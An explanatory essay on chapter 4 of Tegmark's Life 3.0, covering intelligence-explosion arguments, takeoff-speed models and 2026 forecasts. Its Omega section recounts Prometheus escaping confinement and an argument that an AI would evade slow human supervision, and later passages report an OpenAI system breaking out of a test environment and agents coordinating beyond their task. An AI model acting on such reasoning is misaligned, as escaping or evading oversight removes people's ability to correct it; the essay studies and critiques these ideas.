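# Max Tegmark on the intelligence explosion (Life 3.0, chapter 4)

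## What does the chapter argue, and what stories does it tell?

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a book for general readers, he discusses how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect work, law, war and eventually the whole future of life. In chapter 4, "Intelligence Explosion?", he asks whether AI could take over the world, or let some group of people do so.

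Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by this loop. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI. Tegmark contrasts a fast takeoff, which takes days, with a slow one, which takes decades.

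Some AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than Tegmark does. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Associated Press reporters found that some companies apply the phrase to any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others, like Tegmark, keep it for AI that does the work with full autonomy. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told them that recursive self-improvement in the loose sense has been going on for years, because researchers already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

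The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

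"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises imply that a machine can design a better one, but not how much better it would be or whether the next improvement would be harder to find than the last. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the same passage and treats both the explosion and the self-improvement behind it as speculative.

### Three steps to a takeover

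Tegmark dismisses the film version of an AI takeover, with its gun-toting robots, as silly. A real one would need three steps:

- Someone builds human-level AGI.
- They use this AGI to create superintelligence.
- They use the superintelligence to take over the world, or unleash it and it takes over by itself.

Tegmark argues only that each step is hard to dismiss. His case for the first step is partly about physics and partly about hardware. A brain is matter that computes, and no known law of physics forbids a more intelligent arrangement. On hardware, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion calculations per second to match a human retina, and that the whole brain does about ten thousand times as much. That makes ten trillion per second, roughly what a $1,000 computer could do in 2015. Simulating a brain would take far more, typically around a hundred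 quadrillion, but the fastest supercomputer of 2016 had about that much power. So by 2017 a lack of hardware was no longer a strong reason to rule AGI out, although nobody knew how far away the software was.

The second step follows almost directly from the definition of AGI. If AGI can do any intellectual task, it can do AI research, and so it can design better AGI until it reaches limits set by physics, which seem to lie far above the human level. Good made the same argument but began with a machine already far beyond people. Tegmark's version starts at the human level, and a machine that is only as good as its designers adds little unless it is also faster or cheaper than they are.

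For the third step Tegmark relies on an analogy. Humans dominate other animals by outsmarting them, so something much smarter could dominate humans.

Tegmark himself calls these arguments "frustratingly vague." They also don't establish how likely a takeover is. If each of the three steps had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all three would be one in eight. He gives no such numbers and turns to detailed stories.

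### The Omega story

The main story is the book's prelude, which Tegmark asks readers to have fresh in mind for chapter 4. A secret team inside a technology company, the Omegas, has built an AI called Prometheus. It lags far behind people in many areas, such as social skills, but because the team believes Good's argument, they have worked hard to make it good at one task, programming AI systems. At launch it is slightly worse at this than they are, but it makes up for that with speed, putting the equivalent of thousands of person-years into the problem.

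| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9 a.m. | The team starts Prometheus, with no connection to the internet |
| 10 a.m. | Prometheus completes its first redesign of itself, which is slightly better but still below human level |
| 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks |
| Friday night | Version 10.0 goes to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks |
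| Sunday night | The team watches the first animated film by Prometheus |
| About 1 month | The team's new media company takes in $10 million a day |
| About 3 months | Revenue passes $100 million a day |
| Within 1 year | The team adds free news channels around the world |
| About 2 years | The team makes better computer hardware than the world has ever known, and its news channels move from winning trust to persuading |
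| Later, with no date | Parties that share the team's slogans win election after election, and an alliance of its companies becomes in effect a world government |

The team first makes money by having Prometheus do paid tasks. Prometheus can do about half of the categories of task on the market acceptably well. The team earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on cloud computing, and customers typically pay after about eight hours, so it can double its money three times a day. It limits its earnings to around $1 million a day because larger earnings would draw attention.

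These figures are consistent with each other. A stake of about $18,000 on Friday evening would grow to $143,000 by Saturday evening and $1.14 million by Sunday evening, a profit of $1 million on the last day. Prometheus itself goes through four redesigns in the first five hours. Tegmark doesn't explain how he arrived at that pace, though he returns to the question of speed later in the chapter, with an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

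The ending is also vaguer than the beginning. The prelude doesn't date the completed takeover, and in chapter 4 Tegmark writes of "many years" in one place and "a matter of years" in another. The Omegas' caution accounts for most of that time. They fear that Prometheus will escape, so they refuse to sell any software it makes that they can't safely confine. That rules out computer games, where they had hoped to turn $1 million of computing into $250 million within about a week.

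Tegmark set the story in the economy of his own day for simplicity. He adds in a note that most researchers thought human-level AI was at least decades away.

### A tyrant, and an escape

The Omegas of the prelude seem to mean well. Tegmark then supposes that their chief executive has the aims of Hitler or Stalin, or that power corrupts him. Prometheus could read every message, listen to every call and work out where most people are at any moment. The state could make everyone wear a bracelet that reports on and punishes them. An automated system wouldn't refuse to carry out a massacre, as human police sometimes do, so Tegmark thinks it would be virtually impossible to overthrow such a state. A leader with less patience could skip the elections and have Prometheus invent new weapons. The chief executive might also lose control, since armed agents of his own or a foreign government might seize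 the technology first.

In the other dark version, no human is in charge. Prometheus escapes its confinement and carries out something like the Omegas' plan, but much faster. It earns its first million dollars in a day, sells the games the team had been afraid to sell, and builds secret robot factories.

Drawing on Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, Tegmark explains why the AI would want to escape even if the Omegas had given it a good goal. In his analogy, a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. You want to show them how to plant food, but they won't let you out to do it because they fear you would overpower them. You could write instructions, but first you would have to teach them to read. They won't bring you power tools because they can't tell whether you could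 use them to break out. Tegmark bets that you would try to get out even though you like the children and share their goal, because you could do far more for them from outside.

In this argument, Prometheus is in the same position with the Omegas as the adult is with the children. It would have reason to escape even without resentment or a wish for freedom, because their supervision slows its work and the delay gives other people time to thwart the plan. Knowing that the Omegas chose its goal wouldn't make it loyal to them. Tegmark compares this to birth control. Evolution gave humans a desire for sex because sex leads to reproduction, but many people now satisfy the desire while avoiding reproduction.

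Prometheus's reason to escape depends heavily on how its goal is worded. Tegmark supposes that the Omegas want humanity to flourish "as fast as possible", and under that instruction any wait for permission is a harmful delay. If the goal also gave weight to staying under human control, Prometheus would have less reason to escape, but the builders would have to specify that part correctly and it would have to survive each redesign. The analogy also makes Prometheus seem more trustworthy than it should, because readers put themselves in the adult's place and trust their own idea of what is good for children. The Omegas can't have that confidence in an AI whose goals, they admit, might change as it improves itself.

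### Why he begins with the extremes

The stories about the Omegas and Prometheus share a fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome, meaning that a single entity, human or machine, controls the world. Tegmark reports that serious researchers disagree about how likely either feature is, and concludes that nobody knows. The rest of the chapter covers slower takeoffs, power that stays divided, and human minds that run as software.

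Tegmark begins with the dramatic cases because he thinks that unless people can convince themselves a fast takeover is extremely unlikely, they should understand it well enough to take precautions before it is too late. He says he chose these cases "not because they're necessarily the most likely". His argument is a good reason to study a fast takeover, but it is no evidence that one will happen. The chapter spends many pages on vivid detail about Prometheus and almost none on a slow, competitive alternative, so a reader can easily lose track of that difference.

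At the end of the chapter, Tegmark urges people to ask what should happen instead of what will happen. If a superior alien civilisation were on its way to Earth, people could only wonder what it would do, but they would build a superior AI themselves and so shape the outcome. He warns that they are unlikely to get a good future without knowing what they want. This is harder than it sounds in his own stories. In the prelude, for example, a handful of people choose the future in secret.

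### When AGI might arrive

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico and polled them on when human-level AGI would be at least 50% likely. According to Tegmark, the median answer was 2055, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. At a follow-up conference two years later, the median had fallen to 2047. Other experts dismissed the prospect, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who told Tegmark he was 100% sure that AGI wouldn't arrive in Tegmark's lifetime.

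Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the November 2026 forecast of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how soon advanced AI will arrive. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress considerably. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is narrower than AGI and very similar to what the Omegas wanted. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That is a higher bar than Tegmark's AGI, and the date is about two decades before the 2047 guess.

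The new forecast relies heavily on one report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. That is a reason to be less confident in the 2027 date. It is a weaker reason to return to the older dates, because even the slowest of the simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues tried, based on what staff say about their own productivity, gives the middle of 2028.

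### Tegmark's position since 2017

The intelligence explosion has also become a more respectable worry. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set one off. The same month, Anthony Aguirre told the Associated Press that fully autonomous self-improvement was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Aguirre is a physics professor who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and now runs it, and readers could easily mistake him for Tegmark.

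Tegmark's own statements that autumn dealt with superintelligence more broadly, and he had moved from asking what people want to telling governments what to do. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported his call for an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. *Etzioni on AI* (2026), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's account of his debate with Tegmark, records that neither man expects companies to restrain themselves and that both think AI systems should get only the access they need. They disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error was to blame when an OpenAI system broke out of its closed test environment that summer. By the end of October, Tegmark was telling the newspaper Corriere della Sera that AI was "already out of control" and that the world had to step in, according to L'Italiano's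 *L'Ai è già fuori controllo* (2026).

He gave his reasons at more length in an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, which InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) summarised. He said superintelligent AI would be more like a new species than a tool, because a species is something that can maintain its complexity and copy itself, which is nearly word for word how he defined life in 2017. He said people keep horses because they are useful or because people like them, but destroy ants that get in the way, and humans with no say over superintelligent robots might be in the ants' position. He asked whether humans would still be in charge of the Earth once such a species existed and, if not, why they should agree to give that up.

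## How fast could machines improve themselves?

In Tegmark's story, Prometheus redesigns itself four times in five hours. To ask how fast a real system might improve, he borrows a formula from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of quality effort that goes into making an AI smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Bostrom gives no units for either, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a date. It still helps show where people disagree, because two people who expect the same effort may expect different amounts of progress from it.

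### Three kinds of growth

At first humans supply nearly all the effort. The AI starts to supply most of it at a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, optimization power rises with the AI's intelligence, I, and in the simplest version the two are equal. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance. In the table, dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence changes, k is a constant, and the first doubling takes a year in every case.

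| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth | Time for the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k) | dI/dt = I/k | Exponential | 1 year, 1 year, 1 year |
| Rises with intelligence (kI) | dI/dt = 1/k | Linear | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years |
| Falls with intelligence (k/I) | dI/dt = I²/k | Infinite after 2 years | 1 year, 6 months, 3 months |

Bostrom gives a version of the third case in which outside effort alone doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. At the crossover, when the AI's own effort matches the outside effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover and becomes infinite at 18 months. He means this as an illustration, since physical limits would stop the process first.

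The second case supports the sceptics. Benthall (2017) worked it out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* and concluded that there would be no explosion if recalcitrance kept pace with intelligence, for instance because the AI made the easy improvements first. He says Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility. Bostrom does discuss easy improvements running out, but doesn't work out the consequences.

Benthall also argues that a machine can't get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself. Once its calculations are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows, it needs better data from the outside world to improve further. That is a reasonable account of where self-improvement must end, but we can't tell from it how close today's systems are to that limit.

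Tegmark keeps an open mind about recalcitrance but thinks optimization power is overwhelmingly likely to grow rapidly. He calls any process that keeps doubling at regular intervals an explosion. By that definition ordinary economic growth is an explosion too, so we need to know the doubling time to judge how fast an explosion is.

Tegmark's contrast of "days, not decades" leaves out Bostrom's third category, a moderate takeoff lasting months or years, in which people have some chance to respond but not enough time to build new institutions. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. Most of the serious projections made in 2026 fall between days and decades.

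### Overhangs and wages

Tegmark's first condition for a fast takeoff is that the AI can improve through new software alone. He thinks software might take seconds, minutes or hours to write, while new hardware might take months or years.

Better software alone can bring large gains if there is a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that the software could use immediately. The Omegas have one because they made up for poor software with vast amounts of hardware. They also have a content overhang, because the internet is full of text that Prometheus can't use until it gets smarter. Bostrom imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed. It could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

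The content overhang has mostly gone. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models reached human level, so there is no unread library waiting for them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. (This is the September 2026 warning that Hinton and Bengio joined.)

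The hardware overhang looks larger than ever, because AI companies have built huge data centres to serve their customers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could match the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, which may well be wrong for the first one.

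Tegmark's other condition is that AGI must cost far less than human programmers. If the first human-level AGI cost $1 million for each hour of human-level work, it would make headlines, but nobody would use it to improve itself, because human programmers are far cheaper. People would gradually cut the cost to $100,000 an hour, then $10,000, and eventually $1. Once the cost is far below a programmer's wage, the explosion begins, because the company can lay off its programmers and spend the money on computing, which cuts the cost further.

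The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the drop from $1 million to $1 would take about 5.4 years, and the drop to $100, which is nearer to a programmer's wage, would take 3.6. But the rate varies a lot by task. Chan and colleagues cite falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so the whole drop could take between about two years and a little over six. These are also rough guides because they use the cost of reaching a benchmark score rather than the cost of an hour of research.

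In practice, AI became cheaper than people at some research tasks while it still couldn't do others, and companies handed over the work piece by piece rather than at a single threshold.

### What is intelligence made of?

Whether recalcitrance is high or low depends partly on what intelligence is, the subject of the best-known argument about "foom". *Foom & Doom 1* describes a typical foom as a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, on very little computing power. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about foom at length on a shared blog in 2008.

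Yudkowsky set out his side more fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thinks the central question is what return an AI gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. To show how much can depend on a small number, he describes the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At the same ratio, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a few of the neutrons had not come out late. Enrico Fermi understood neutrons well enough to control the reaction, but nobody understands thinking that well.

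Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- In a "fizzle", each improvement costs far more than the last, and even millions of artificial geniuses add little.
- In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation.
- In an "explosion", one system improves itself much faster than the world around it.

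Tegmark expects high returns from self-improvement, partly because of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that large gains in intelligence don't become exponentially harder to find. Humans also built science and industry without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do the equivalent of both. The argument from evolution is suggestive at best (he calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified"), because engineers may struggle to do what natural selection did easily.

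Hanson thinks ability comes mostly from many separate skills and a large stock of knowledge. On this view, there is no master algorithm to improve, and progress comes from many people adding many pieces. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his 2017 review of *Life 3.0*, Hanson points out that students mostly learn specific skills and are notoriously bad at applying them elsewhere. He complains that Tegmark merely suspects that a simple and powerful design exists and is easy to find. The closest precedent Hanson can think of is the human ability to talk, reason and copy, and even with that ability people took roughly a million years to take over.

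The charge is mostly fair, though Hanson quotes the key sentence out of context. When Tegmark writes that he suspects there are "simpler ways to build human-level thinking machines", he is explaining why engineers probably won't need to copy the brain, not discussing speed. But the Omega story does need a design that one small team can find and that improves very quickly, and the chapter gives little reason to think such a design exists. Hanson also makes a smaller mistake when he writes that Prometheus manages without vast amounts of hardware, since Tegmark says the opposite.

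Events since then partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky was right that a general method could go very far. Companies train a large network to predict text, then train it further on tasks and feedback, and the same recipe has produced systems that write code, prove theorems and answer medical questions. It beat the approach of Cyc, a project to build intelligence from a vast database of logically connected facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's predictions, lists those about Cyc's prospects among the easy ones to judge, and identifies Yudkowsky as the one who doubted the project.

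But the recipe needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, which is much closer to Hanson's picture than to a brain in a basement. Skills also still depend on training in particular areas. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding relied on tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer. It is less clear how well this approach will work in biology, where a test may require a slow and costly experiment. So a general learning method exists, but it still needs content.

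Yudkowsky's warnings no longer depend on a "foom", a sudden leap to superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would be fatal even if it arrived gradually. Speed still matters to their case, since a slower rise might give people more chances to find and correct mistakes.

### Measuring the loop

By 2026 researchers had better evidence than analogies, because AI was doing part of the research. Chan and colleagues report figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that work would have taken people 26% of their time and now takes none, and everything else goes at its old pace, research speeds up by only about 35%. The remaining work soon becomes the bottleneck, so automating the last few tasks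 speeds up research more than automating the first few.

The AI Futures Project relied on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend holds, they will reach a working month in about nine or ten months.

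A steady doubling time means only exponential growth, but the doubling used to take about seven months, so growth has sped up somewhat. It isn't clear how much of the speedup comes from AI helping with research, since companies were also spending far more on computing.

Chan and colleagues then ask what happens after AI takes over all of the research. They write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, and use an equation from the economics of innovation:

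dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, better software means more or better researchers, so they let E grow in proportion to A. They call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1.

Estimates of r from past AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

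This is the most concrete forecast of an intelligence explosion so far, but it rests on uncertain estimates. In two of the three subfields, the range of plausible values for r extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more computing power.

The value of λ is also odd. At 1.40, twice as many researchers produce more than twice as much progress, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as a reason to expect less. The Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord follows standard growth theory in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and takes λ to be at most 1. If λ is 1 and β is unchanged, r falls to 0.99 and the acceleration disappears. If λ is 1 and β falls enough to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. Neither result is a proper new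 estimate, because λ and β come from the same data, but a small change in the assumptions makes a large difference.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow or stop the loop. The first is diminishing returns, which r is meant to capture. The second is the need for computing power and data. If experiments must grow along with the largest models, software alone can't produce an explosion, but nobody outside the companies has the data to settle whether they must. The third is work that is hard to automate, and the fourth is work that takes time, such as a long training run. The tenfold projection accounts only for diminishing returns.

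They also accept that AI hasn't yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that one isn't imminent. Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, has come to doubt that AI safety debates should centre on the question.

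The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view and expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answered a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of this. Patel conceded much of the point. He has long argued that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and he rejects the idea that GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. The reader's objection is weaker against Patel because his forecast doesn't assume that current models are good enough. It requires AI to gain the missing abilities soon, however.

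### Why the length of each round matters

The growth equations above treat improvement as continuous, but a real AI project proceeds in rounds. Researchers build a system, the system helps them build the next one, and that one has to be ready before it can help. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can go to infinity in finite time.

Tegmark takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and the fourth a quarter. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

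Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of self-improvement shrink toward zero length quickly enough for their total duration to be finite, and capability keeps rising without limit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into four years, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so total growth stays finite.

Large training runs can take three months or more. If each round in Solomonoff's series takes at least three months, the rounds last 24, 12 and 6 months, and then 3 months each. After four years the computers are 32 times faster instead of infinitely fast. Their speed still doubles every three months after that, which is a 16-fold increase each year.

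It also counts against the pace of the Omega story. Tegmark assumed that new software might take hours, but in today's AI, a new model still has to be trained after its code is written. Some rounds are shorter, since an AI can rewrite the program that manages its tools within seconds, and developers can keep training an existing model without starting again. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the system changes. Loops that involve making better chips can be far slower, and he estimates that a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology would take on the order of decades. A takeoff in months or years fits these numbers better than one in days.

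Ord also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity. His r is 1 + λ − β, the power to which A is raised in the growth equation, while Chan and colleagues' r is λ/β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and theirs is 2.

Rising growth rates wouldn't prove that a capability is heading for infinity either. Ord gives the example of one that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In many models, this would be the start of a curve heading for infinity, but if the rate keeps rising by the same amount each month, the curve never reaches it. METR's time horizon could become infinite without the AI becoming infinitely intelligent, because the AI would only have to stop failing at the kinds of task in the test. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

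## Would one actor end up in control, or many?

The pace of a takeoff also affects who ends up in charge. Tegmark takes this point from Bostrom, who calls a lead large enough to take control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage." If one project goes from human-level AI to superintelligence within days, nobody else has time to copy its technology. If the same progress takes decades, rivals can catch up, which makes a multipolar outcome more likely, where power stays divided among many independent entities.

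Slow progress would also have ruined the Omegas' business. They get rich because nobody else has anything like Prometheus. If other companies had software that could do the same paid tasks, competition would drive prices down to almost nothing and wipe out the Omegas' profits. Tegmark says it is hard to double your money even once a year in such a market.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, exactly four months behind. The leader's advantage is then the factor by which it grows in four months, or 2^(4/d), where d is the doubling time in months.

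| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.26 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 times |
| Month | 16 times |
| Week | About 165,000 times |

(The 3.6 months is the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which is only one measure of capability.)

The calculation assumes that the delay stays fixed. The rival could close the gap by hiring the leader's staff, stealing its software or learning from its published work. The gap could also grow if the leader has more computing power or keeps its best models for its own research instead of selling them. Nobody knows what ratio would be enough to take over the world.

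An actor with a decisive advantage might also not use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't conquer the world. He thinks an AI would be more likely to use its advantage, because it might not share human caution about downsides and risks and wouldn't have to hold a coalition of people together.

### Why power forms hierarchies

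Tegmark then leaves AI aside and asks whether power in nature tends to be concentrated or spread out, and he answers that it is both. Cells cooperate so closely that they form bodies and leave many decisions to a brain. People form companies and nations and give up some power to a boss or a government, and some nations give up a little of their power to organizations such as the European Union. At the highest level, nations and multinational companies still compete.

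He explains these arrangements using the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. He gives no numbers, but a standard two-player game illustrates the concept. Each player either cooperates or cheats, and the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| What the players do | No enforcer | An enforcer fines each cheat 3 |
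|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A cheats, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A cooperates, B cheats | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Both cheat | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |

Without an enforcer, each player does better by cheating, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they would both prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating. With the fine, a cheat gets only 2 if the other player cooperates and −2 if the other cheats, while a cooperator still gets 3 and 0. Both players now do better by cooperating, so neither has to pay the fine.

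However, a player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, so a fine of 3 works only if the enforcer catches more than two-thirds of cheats. Each player is also only 2 better off than before, so if the enforcer takes more than that in taxes, they would be better off without it. Tegmark makes the same point about governments, which risk being overthrown if they give their citizens too little in return for obedience.

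He thinks technology has been adding levels to these hierarchies for billions of years. Better transport makes coordination more valuable and better communication makes it easier. Nervous systems and blood vessels made large animals possible, and language made villages possible. Some inventions also shift power within a hierarchy. Surveillance strengthens the people at the top, while cryptography and online access to a free press strengthen everyone else.

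Tegmark concludes that a unipolar world would probably now be stable too. He imagines an Earth where everyone shares a language, a culture, values and a level of prosperity, and where nations have police but no armies and act like states in a federation. Today's technology would probably be enough to run it. That is plausible, but his scenario leaves out most of the reasons people have for rebelling. He also doesn't explain how a world of rival nations could get there, as he acknowledges. In the game without an enforcer, a player who starts cooperating alone sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0, and a nation that disarmed alone could fare just as badly.

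### How much could one AI control?

Physics limits how closely a central power could manage the rest. Light travels roughly 300,000 kilometres a second and Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so a message to the far side and back takes at least 0.085 seconds, about as long as a human thought. Tegmark infers that an AI with a brain the size of Earth could have "truly global thoughts" only about as fast as a person.

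A small AI in one place could think much faster. Tegmark imagines one that performs an operation every billionth of a second, or 100 million operations during a wait of 0.1 seconds. If each operation corresponds to a human thought lasting 0.1 seconds, the wait would feel like 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. For this AI, asking the centre for permission would be as slow as getting everyday decisions approved by letter across the Atlantic in Columbus's time.

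This exaggerates the problem, because one computer operation does far less than one human thought. If a thought took a million operations, the wait would feel like ten seconds. Today's models are also much slower than the AI Tegmark describes. Google's Gemini 4 Neon writes about 110 tokens a second, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, it could write only about 11 tokens during the wait, which is less than a sentence.

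Still, no central AI could approve every decision on the planet. It would have to let copies or modules of itself act alone, and if these learned from different experiences and rewrote themselves separately, they might develop different goals. Tegmark calls this mind fragmentation. In his story, Prometheus faces the same problem controlling its modules that the Omegas had controlling Prometheus, so before escaping, it makes sure that the modules have the goals and incentives to act as one.

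One recent incident suggests that copies of a model can easily work together. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents security tests to complete in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated and went far beyond their task. Their tasks were nearly the same, however, so this is weak evidence about whether copies would work together after years of changing in different places.

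### One winner or a balance of power

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single authority that makes the decisions at the highest level. It could be a dictator, a superintelligent AI or a democratic world government, so it isn't bad by definition. A singleton could, for example, end arms races that no single country can safely leave.

In Bostrom's competitive multipolar world, owners can copy digital workers as easily as any other software, and competition pushes wages down to the cost of running one more copy. People who own shares or land could become very rich as the economy grows, but people who depend on wages couldn't earn enough to eat. He also thinks this world might not stay divided, because a later advance could still give someone a decisive advantage.

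Hanson thinks a single winner would not fit the historical pattern. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, he writes that technology has mostly improved gradually and that teams have usually had only modest leads. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he also stressed that innovations spread as firms copy and buy one another's improvements. He accepts that a team with a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead if it kept the method secret, but that is little evidence of how likely anyone is to find such a method.

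He is equally unimpressed by the trend toward coordination over larger distances, arguing that a slow historical trend hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over the world. He is right, but Tegmark's case for a quick takeover depends on the speed of the takeoff, not on this trend. Tegmark uses the trend to predict larger hierarchies, and he leaves open whether they will bring more control from the top or more freedom for individuals.

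Tegmark returns to the subject in chapter 5, asking why several superintelligences should stay in balance for millennia when they might merge or the smartest might take over. If rival groups of humans each controlled a superintelligence, whoever believed theirs was stronger might be tempted to strike first, and the war could leave only one AI. Hanson sees no reason to put much weight on the suspicion that many AIs naturally become one. He says this "just isn't what we've usually seen in related systems so far."

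Hanson has the stronger argument for a world that changes slowly. Tegmark asks a question but gives little argument, and by his own game theory a balance can last as long as an attack would leave the attacker worse off. Nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with one another for roughly that reason. But if capability doubled every few weeks, a country that was slightly behind could expect to be helpless within months. It would then have a reason to attack while it still could, and there is little historical evidence to go on for that situation.

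### How large the leads are in 2026

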